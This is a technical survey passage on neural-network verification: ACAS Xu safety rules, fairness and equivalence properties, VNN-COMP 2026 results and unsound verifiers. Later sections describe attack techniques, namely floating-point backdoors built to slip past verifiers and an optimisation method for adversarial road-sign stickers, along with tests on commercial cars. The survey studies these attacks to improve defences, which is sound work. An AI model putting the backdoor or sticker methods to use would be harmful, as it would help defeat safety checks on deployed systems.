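In 2017, Katz and colleagues refuted rule 2 on 35 of the 36 networks on which they tested it, and rule 8 on the only network on which they tested it. They ran out of time on rule 7 and on four of the networks for rule 1. Some of their proofs took days. The 2026 competition checked 186 combinations of rule and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers settled all of them, proving that the rule held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

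A quarter of the checks therefore ended in a violation, but some violations are more serious than others. A network that breaks rule 2 rates "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. It then recommends an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but does not cause a collision. Breaking rule 3 is more serious because the network gives the pilot no warning about an aircraft flying straight at them.

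### Monotonicity

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The two-input network is monotonic in x₂. Raising x₂ never lowers h₁ and never raises h₂, so m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 never falls.

Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last from sensor readings taken during flight. Airlines could use such estimates to service parts when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. Some specifications require monotonicity. Each of these specifications takes one recorded input and shifts readings by between 5% and 20%. The prediction for the original input is a known number, so the verifier can compare the predictions for the shifted inputs with it using a single run of the network. Other specifications require robustness, or require the predicted lifetime to stay within an expected range when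 the readings are within given ranges.

Seven verifiers settled all 62 combinations of specification and network in 2026, proving that the specification held in 45 and failed in 17. The published totals combine the different kinds of property, so they don't show how many of the 17 failures were violations of monotonicity.

Another benchmark covers networks that help to run computer systems. Some estimate how many database records match a query, and others choose the quality of streamed video. Some of the specifications require monotonicity, meaning that the larger of two inputs must give the larger output, while many others limit prediction errors. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 combinations of specification and network in this benchmark.

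### Fairness as independence from a protected attribute

Individual fairness requires a model to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate a violation with a small network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 0.1·(max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) + max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)).

The decision is positive if f is at least 0. The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8. For the input (4, 0), f is 1 − 0.1·(4 + 4) = 0.2, so the decision is positive. For (8, 0), f is −0.6, so the decision is negative, although only the protected attribute has changed. These two inputs are a counterexample to the property. Neither person needs a label, because the property requires only that the decisions match.

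A broader version also lets the other attributes differ slightly, for example by a few years of age. More pairs of people then count as similar, so the property is harder to satisfy. As with strict global robustness, requiring it for every possible person would force the model to give everyone the same decision. Ma and colleagues require it only around selected people. They adjusted networks trained on four standard datasets until they could prove fairness for everyone similar to those people.

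### A network and its compressed copy

Engineers often prune a network by setting some of its weights to zero, which makes it smaller and faster, and then retrain the remaining weights. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, point out that equivalence is comparatively easy to specify, because the original network supplies the reference answers. They consider two established versions:

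- ε-equivalence requires ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every permitted input x.
- Top-1 equivalence requires both networks to choose the same class.

Neither ε-equivalence nor Top-1 equivalence implies the other. Scores of (2.00, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.00) are very close but give different classes, while (5, 0) and (50, 0) are far apart but give the same class. Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a violation of Top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence.

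One can check ε-equivalence with an ordinary verifier by joining the two networks into one that outputs their difference. But this often works poorly, because the verifier tends to bound the two halves separately. Suppose f₁(x) = x, f₂(x) = 1.01x, and x lies between 0 and 10. The separate ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 10.1, which allow a difference of up to 10.1. The true difference, 0.01x, is at most 0.1. Differential verification avoids this problem by tracking the difference from layer to layer, alongside the ranges of both networks.

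Teuber and colleagues built a verifier, VeryDiff, that does this with zonotopes. For ε-equivalence, its median speed-up was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

However, tracking the difference did not help with Top-1 equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation is fundamental. If each score differs by at most 0.01 between the networks, the gap between two scores can change by at most 0.02. This proves that the networks agree wherever the winning class leads by more than 0.02, but it cannot prove that they agree on inputs closer to a tie. Two networks with slightly different weights will usually disagree on some of those inputs, so Top-1 equivalence is unlikely to hold over a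 large region.

They therefore proposed a property that requires agreement only where the original network is confident. VeryDiff proved it for 327% more test queries than α,β-CROWN. The property is also closer to what an engineer needs, since a changed answer matters less when the original network was almost undecided. But it relies on the network's confidence being meaningful, and networks can be very confident about meaningless images.

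### Networks that merge different inputs

Cui and colleagues use "invertible" in a different sense from the 2018 catalogue. For them, a network is invertible on a region if no two inputs in the region give the same output. In Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, the test for a region B is to

maximise ‖x − y‖ subject to f(x) = f(y), with x and y in B.

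A mixed-integer program can check whether a ReLU network is invertible on a region B. It finds the maximum distance between two inputs x and y in B that have the same output, using two copies of the network's ReLU constraints, one for each input. If the maximum is 0, the network is invertible on B. Otherwise, the solver returns two different inputs with the same output, which proves that the network is not invertible there. Repeating the test with regions of different sizes gives the largest radius around a point within which the network is invertible. For a random network with one input and 20 hidden neurons, this radius was 0.322 around the input −1.

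A network that predicts how a physical system changes should send different states to different states. Under smooth differential equations, two different states cannot become the same state after the same length of time, so a network that merges them predicts something impossible. Standard numerical methods can also make this mistake. For the equation dX/dt = X², the simplest method with a time step of 0.1 computes X + 0.1X², which sends both 0 and −10 to 0. With a time step of 1, it sends both 0 and −1 to 0, so a longer step brings the false match closer to the states of interest.

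Cui and colleagues also compared a network with pruned copies of itself. They trained network A to predict the motion of an oscillator from starting states between −3 and 3 in each of two dimensions. A was invertible up to an L-infinity distance of 3.082 from the origin, which covers all the starting states. They then made nine copies with 40% to 60% of the weights removed. Within that distance, A's output determined each copy's output, because the input can be recovered from A's output and run through the copy. The distance within which a copy's output was certified to determine A's output ranged from 2.65 to 4.55 and was below 3 for only one copy.

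This is weaker than equivalence, because it shows only that one network's outputs could be converted into the other's, which can be true even if the two disagree on every input. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

### Queries about two runs or two networks

Several of these properties compare two unknown outputs. Monotonicity over a whole region, fairness, and Cui and colleagues' version of invertibility each involve two runs of one network, while equivalence involves two networks. In VNN-LIB 1.0, names beginning with X always referred to the input of a single network and names beginning with Y to its output, so users had to merge networks before comparing them.

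Users also modified networks to get around other limits of the format. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the specification requires the network's output to stay close to a linear function of its input. The designers added connections that copied the input into the output so that the specification could refer to both. Others built sines and cosines into a network for electrical grids because the format had no trigonometric functions.

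Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the 2026 competition adopted it. A query now declares each network and names its inputs and outputs. For the two-input network, a check of monotonicity in x₂ could contain these lines, along with limits on the inputs:

```
(declare-network run1
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
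(declare-network run2 (equal-to run1)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query describes a counterexample to monotonicity, which is a pair of inputs with the same x₁ where the input with the smaller x₂ gives the larger output. If the verifier shows that no such pair exists, it has proved that the output is monotonic in x₂.

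"Equal-to" means both runs use the same model file. "Isomorphic-to", used for a retrained or compressed copy, means the two networks have the same structure but may have different weights. Roy and colleagues expect these declarations to make verifiers much faster, because a verifier can reuse its deductions about one network when it analyses the other. VeryDiff's results make this speedup plausible.

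Version 2.0 also lets a specification refer to hidden layers and requires it to state the number format of each input and output. Isomorphic networks may use different number formats, as a compressed copy and its original often do, but the standard does not yet allow a direct comparison between values in different formats. If the original outputs 32-bit numbers and the copy outputs 16-bit ones, someone must add a conversion to one of the networks before a query can compare them.

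Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition apply the new features to ACAS Xu, and both exist only in version 2.0. One has 50 monotonicity queries and the other has 50 queries about isomorphic networks, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per query. They belonged to a track of six benchmarks, each of which gave 100 points to the best verifier and proportionally fewer to the others. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, so no verifier did better on either benchmark. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, scored 574, so it earned at least 74% of α,β-CROWN's points on each of the two.

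These scores show that at least two verifiers can handle such queries, but not how many of the 50 either one settled, because the best verifier gets 100 points even if it leaves most queries unsettled. Ladner and colleagues published the results before they had descriptions of the two benchmarks, so it is hard to judge what the answers imply about collision avoidance.

### Where specifications come from

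The ACAS Xu rules express what engineers already knew about avoiding aircraft. The invertibility requirement comes from physics, and equivalence checks use an earlier network's outputs as the expected answers. Some specifications start from a law. For example, European legislation requires chatbots to say that they are not human when a user asks, and one competition benchmark turns this into a property of a small classifier meant to recognise the question.

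Its designers took sentences in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and generated rewordings of each. A language model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box containing all its versions, and the specification requires the classifier to recognise every point in the box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box, and many points inside a box correspond to no sentence. The law is clear enough, but a proof that the classifier meets the specification cannot reveal these gaps in how the law was translated into numbers.

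Many networks have no written requirements. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that derives candidate rules from the network itself:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record which neurons in one layer are on or off, or their exact values.
2. Record whether each output has the desired property, such as correctly identifying a handwritten 2.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the property from the neurons.
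4. Turn each branch that is always right on these inputs into a rule.
5. Test the rules on other inputs, and try to prove the most widely applicable ones with a solver.

On an MNIST network, one rule for the digit 2 covered 917 training images without an error. Among the held-out images that matched it, the network correctly identified 94.66% as 2s, so the rule is not true in general. A rule for the digit 5 made no errors on held-out images and covered 78.18% of the relevant ones. This is much better evidence, but it does not prove the rule.

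If the solver cannot prove a rule for a box around all the matching inputs, the tool first fixes the neurons in the chosen layer to the values they take for one known image. If that also fails, it fixes the input to the image itself. This last attempt always succeeds, because it only confirms an answer the network has already given. A successful proof may cover a large region or a single image, so the user has to check which. Even a proof for a large region describes what the network does, like the neuron patterns of Geng and colleagues, and someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is desirable.

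### When the rule is wrong or incomplete

Only the first four rules apply to most of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. A network could satisfy all four and still advise a sharp right turn in every situation, even with an intruder close by on the right. Such a network could always give "strong right" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" a score of 1,000, and every other advisory a score of 2,000. It would satisfy rule 1 because 1,000 is below the limit of 1,500, rule 2 because "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, and rules 3 and 4 because "clear of conflict" never has the best.

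The rules are few and narrow. In rule 3, an intruder is "straight ahead" only if it is within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's course and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. A proof of rule 3 therefore does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet, where a warning is more urgent.

Fairness has a similar weakness. A model that rejects everyone satisfies fairness, and so does one that ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode that largely reveals it. A proof that a copy is equivalent to the original guarantees that it has the same faults, so if the original violates rule 8, an exact copy does too.

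A rule can also be wrong. One local robustness property proved on MNIST required a network to keep the same answer after the digit had changed. When the rule is wrong, neither a proof nor a counterexample shows whether the network is correct. For example, if a sensor reading can rise without wear during normal operation, a network that breaks a monotonicity rule for that sensor may still predict the part's lifetime correctly.

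An engineer can catch some of these mistakes by testing a specification on a network that ought to fail it. A network that gives the same output for every input is the easiest to try. With suitable scores, it passes the first four ACAS Xu rules, and it always passes the monotonicity and fairness tests. It also passes the printed invertibility formula if at least one input is permitted. The network that always outputs a right turn would fail rules 6 and 10, but the standard benchmark applies each of those rules to only one network.

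## How far verifiers reach and when their answers are wrong

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, is the closest thing the field has to a controlled comparison. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen verifiers on rented machines of equal price, and each team chose a machine with either a graphics processor or 64 processor cores. The regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The limits averaged 141 seconds, so an unsolved instance may only need more time.

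A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for giving up, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each of the 24 benchmarks got 100, which made the highest possible total 2,400.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
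| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances (94%) and Vibecheck 3,108 (92%). These shares depend heavily on which instances people submitted. Nearly a third came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. For several image benchmarks, the designers had removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

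SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs projected gradient descent and then α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The advantage of the more elaborate verifiers is therefore mostly in proving properties that hold.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, such as slope optimisation and mixed-integer solving, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new. The result shows that two people with an AI tool can now nearly match a verifier that several universities have built over years. It doesn't show that a novice could do the same, because Bak has developed verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition.

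The 2026 scores cannot be compared directly with the previous year's. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same point system and choice of machines, but only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked verifiers. Since 100 points only means matching the best verifier, a higher total in 2026 does not necessarily mean that verifiers improved. The rankings are easier to compare. α,β-CROWN won both times, while NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth. Without its penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 in 2026 and finished third.

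### Large networks and small queries

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
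| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | under 80,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network. It has only 18 specifications, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and they range from changing one randomly chosen pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values slightly. When few inputs can vary, or inputs can vary only slightly, most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the region, so the verifier has few unstable ReLUs to split, however many weights the network has. The image generators are also large, but only five input numbers can vary.

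Binarised networks are small but were very hard to verify. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and nine of the 45 instances remained unresolved.

α,β-CROWN settled all 100 queries in the two ACAS Xu benchmarks that compare two runs or two networks. It proved 46 of the 50 queries about pairs of networks with the same structure and refuted the other four. It found a counterexample to each of the 50 monotonicity queries, so that benchmark tests whether verifiers can find violations but not whether they can prove monotonicity.

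Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard bound-propagation programs must fit both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. A bound that expresses 4,096 neurons in terms of 150,528 inputs has about 617 million coefficients, or 2.5 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and a verifier needs bounds for many layers. The processors in the competition had 16 or 24 gigabytes. The paper adapts two methods used to train large models so that this data can be divided among several processors.

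### Transformers

The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers cut down the usual architecture and replaced its normalisation step with a simpler one to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the specifications allow changes of just 1/255.

Attention layers are difficult to bound because of the products they compute. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The product xy is −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear lower bound can be at most −1 at the origin, which is halfway between them. The true value there is 0, so the bound is at least 1 too low. For a ReLU with the same input range, the tightest linear upper bound is only 0.5 above the true value at 0. Attention also applies a softmax, which needs its own bounds.

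A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. ACT's result needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed every image for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong. In a similar case in 2023, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a vision-transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

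So far, proofs about GPT-style language models have covered parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. For the first layer, it tested 480 queries, from 12 attention heads at eight positions in five text samples. At ε = 0.005, its method, CPZ, certified 85.4% of them, compared with 8.5% for interval propagation and 0.2% for CROWN.

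The same comparison reports that only 44.8% of queries were "empirically stable" under sampling and projected gradient descent. A query with a counterexample can't have a correct proof, so this figure and the 85.4% can't describe the same property. Even if the 85.4% is right, it concerns the behaviour of one layer and is not a guarantee about the text GPT-2 produces.

Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, Duong, Le and Nguyen, whose title describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a GPT-style model.

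### Training networks that are easier to verify

Designers can also make verification easier through training. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. One version, MTL-IBP, mixes this bound with ordinary adversarial training:

loss = (1 − a)·(loss on an attack's example) + a·(upper bound from interval propagation).

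Increasing a makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, another of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
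| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. Those checks alone used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

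The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, depending on how the unfinished checks would have ended. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it might be the more robust of the two even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

Proving robustness still requires giving up a lot of accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the best certified network in the table has a certified accuracy of 35.49% and misclassifies 43% of the unaltered images. The record network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, but no proof guarantees that accuracy against other attacks.

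Kaulen turned 60 of these checks into a competition benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them and Vibecheck 33.

### Wrong answers in the competition

The organisers usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. They penalise a false proof only if another verifier supplies a counterexample; otherwise, the proof earns 10 points.

SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if it finds no output that violates it. It therefore presents a failed attack as a proof, and its own developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned points for 204 of them. On the image generators, it got credit for nine properties, although no other verifier proved more than eight.

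The scoring gives teams a reason to take this kind of risk. Even if the organisers caught every false claim, a team would raise its expected score by claiming a proof whenever its chance of being right exceeded 150/160, or about 94%. Although that threshold is sensible in a competition, a proof should be far more certain.

The organisers' count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an unfinished verifier, had 955 answers marked wrong, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 marked wrong, all on two benchmarks, with 86 on the sentence classifiers. The published totals don't show how many of these were false proofs.

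### Benchmarks with known answers

One way to catch false proofs is to test verifiers on networks for which the answer is known. The 2026 competition included 100 such networks, which encode random Boolean formulas much like the networks in the NP-completeness proof. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, got all 100 right.

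Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in networks trained on small synthetic inputs:

1. Choose a random input x₀ with a correct label, and a second input x′ close to the edge of the ε-box around it.
2. Train the network to give x′ a wrong class, but only by a small margin.
3. At the same time, train it adversarially to classify everything else in the box correctly. The training uses perturbations from the last 300 rounds, because otherwise fixing one weak spot tends to reopen another.
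4. Run projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, then AutoAttack. Keep the instance only if both fail.

This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks the researchers examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks missed them. Any verifier that reports one of these instances as proved must contain an error.

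α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both rely on the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When windows overlapped, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for a network with a curved activation function and for nearly all the vision-transformer instances. Its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT reported no false proofs on the networks it supported, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou.

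The pooling bug also weakens the usual check on verifiers, which is to compare their answers. Two verifiers that share a library can produce the same false proof, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent programs.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of this kind to the 2026 competition. Its own verifier settled 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck settled 53, but α,β-CROWN got one answer wrong, and the penalty put Vibecheck first. NeuralSAT had eight answers marked wrong.

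### How rounding can break a proof

A verifier can be free of ordinary bugs and still give a wrong answer because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a network computes the margin

m = (1000 + x) − 1000 − 0.5, with x between 1 and 2.

In exact arithmetic, m = x − 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so a verifier can correctly prove that m is always positive. On the three-digit machine, 1000 + x is between 1001 and 1002 and rounds to 1000. Subtracting 1000 leaves 0, so m comes out as −0.5 and the network gives the wrong class for every allowed input. If the machine subtracts 1000 from 1000 first and then adds x, the answer is correct.

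Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. The usual 32-bit format stores every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in that format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

Rounding errors can make a verifier give wrong answers. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden backdoor whose numbers caused errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. The verifier, which was supposed to be complete and sound, missed the backdoor. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated the attack on other verifiers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the backdoor, while the 64-bit β-CROWN and three others detected it. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), also used rounding errors to find inputs that proved two verifiers unsound.

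### When the deployed network is a different function

Szász and colleagues showed that a proof can be correct for a network as mathematically defined but false for the same network when deployed. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a classifier for MNIST digits and used its output to switch a backdoor on or off. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

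Other versions behaved differently depending on the order in which a computer adds numbers. A program can change this order to run faster, and the order it uses depends on the hardware, the software and how many images it processes at once. The table shows the accuracy of one such network.

| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
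| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All the verifiers tested detected the backdoor in this network, but none detected the precision-dependent backdoor when it was set to appear at a precision other than the verifier's own. They also all missed a third kind of network, which misbehaves only when numbers are added in one of a few rare orders. None of the eight environments in the study used such an order, so this failure is possible but has not been seen in practice.

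Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds contain the exact result, and that they also contain the deployed program's rounded result if the verifier performs operations in the same order. If the program's order is unknown or varies from run to run, its rounded result can fall outside the bounds. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

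An attacker builds these networks deliberately, and training is unlikely to produce such a neuron by accident. The result matters most when a buyer verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. For ordinary networks, rounding is a concern mainly for inputs whose margin is close to zero. But attackers and verifiers both search for those inputs, and Szász and colleagues cite work that created adversarial inputs just by reordering the additions.

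### Stricter rules for counterexamples

Rounding had also caused problems in the competition. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification within a small tolerance. Even when a property was true, a counterexample to a slightly looser version of it could therefore count as correct, and two contradictory answers could both earn points.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns its points and overrides any verifier's claim of a proof. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns its points but can't be used to penalise a verifier that claimed a proof.

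Suppose the property requires m > 0. An input with m = −0.01 in the reference run refutes the property, but one with m = 0.00005 earns points without invalidating a rival's proof. This scoring is fairer to both sides, but the competition still can't determine who is right in the second case. The reference run is rounded too, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, so the answer could change on another machine.

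### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it normally gives no evidence that others can check. Some verifiers now also output a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. For the two-input network used earlier, a certificate could list the two cases, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, with the linear bound that proves m is at least 0.5 in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every allowed input and that each bound follows from the constraints. It doesn't have to search for the split or the slopes, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and it can use exact arithmetic.

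A certificate would expose errors like the pooling bug, as long as the checker did not share the faulty code. The main obstacle is size, because branch and bound can examine hundreds of thousands of regions for one property, and the certificate has to justify every region the search discards. Zhou and colleagues also point out that each existing certificate system works with only one verifier. The competition's organisers describe compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal.

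### Proofs about rounded arithmetic

Even a certificate checked in exact arithmetic covers only the network as a mathematical function, without the rounding that occurs when a computer runs it. PyRAT's developers say its analysis also accounts for rounding, but only on CPUs. They used a GPU for larger networks in their 2026 competition entry, so this guarantee does not cover all of its competition results.

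Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give a condition under which rounding makes no difference at all. In the simplest case, all the inputs and weights are whole numbers. For each neuron, add up the absolute values of everything it sums:

M = Σ |wᵢ·xᵢ| + |b|.

If M is at most 2²⁴, every intermediate total is a whole number that the 32-bit format stores exactly, whatever the order of addition. The same holds for fractions such as 3/8 after rescaling. The neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ does not meet this condition, because its M is about twice the limit.

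For other weights, they bound the rounding error layer by layer. A neuron that adds n numbers can be wrong by up to about n/2²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, plus any error passed on from earlier layers. For 785 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the neuron's own rounding error is at most about 0.0005. If the exact margin is larger than the total error at the output, the rounded network chooses the same class as the exact network, whatever the order of addition.

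They used these results to certify 12 of 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. One of them validates card numbers and is provably correct for all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit strings. The weights in most of these networks are small whole numbers or simple fractions, which makes the condition easy to meet. Trained weights rarely have that form, so a trained network would normally need the error bound, which grows with each layer.

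The guarantee also depends on how the network runs. It no longer applies if the software switches to 16-bit numbers or uses certain fast convolution methods, as engineers often do to save time. One certified network, which measures distances in a maze, is provably correct for up to 1.39 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic but gives wrong answers after 684 steps in 16-bit arithmetic.

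## Evidence from physical tests and deployed systems

A proof about a network does not cover the camera that supplies its input or the software that acts on its output. An attacker on the street has to change a physical object rather than pixel values, and a camera then records that object from varying distances and angles and in varying light. In a simple test in 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed perturbed photographs, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that an ImageNet classifier still misclassified many of the resulting images. Fooling a car as it approaches a road sign is harder because the image of the sign keeps changing.

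### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues attacked road signs in 2018. Their method, RP2, searches for one pattern of stickers that works in many photographs of the same sign:

minimise λ·‖M·δ‖ + average over i of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)).

Here δ is the pattern, and M is a mask that confines it to the areas chosen for stickers. Tᵢ shifts, scales and tilts the pattern to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. J is small when the network makes the desired mistake, and λ sets the penalty on large changes. Without the averaging, a pattern might work in one photograph but fail once the car moved a few metres.

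The stickers cover only part of the sign, but anyone can see them. A sticker can turn a white pixel black, so a proof of local robustness at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 would not apply to that change.

Car manufacturers rarely publish their networks, so an attack on a car normally has to transfer from a public one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a report by RP2's designers that it hid signs 63.5% of the time from the network they had designed it on, but only 18.9% of the time from others. A 2022 attack, FTE, had a reported transfer rate of 89.8%. Nearly all such figures came from academic networks.

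### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether these attacks work on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. Three of the cars display either the stop signs or the speed limits that their cameras detect, and the fourth displays both. The researchers put stickers on signs in a rooftop car park and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

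The researchers designed each of three attacks on two public networks and tested the results on five combinations of car and sign. They ran each of the 30 set-ups three times.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Set-ups in which it fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attack worked in all three runs of two set-ups, both involving the same car's stop-sign display, and in no run of the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The earlier figures also failed to predict which attack would work, since the one with the best transfer rate did not fool any car.

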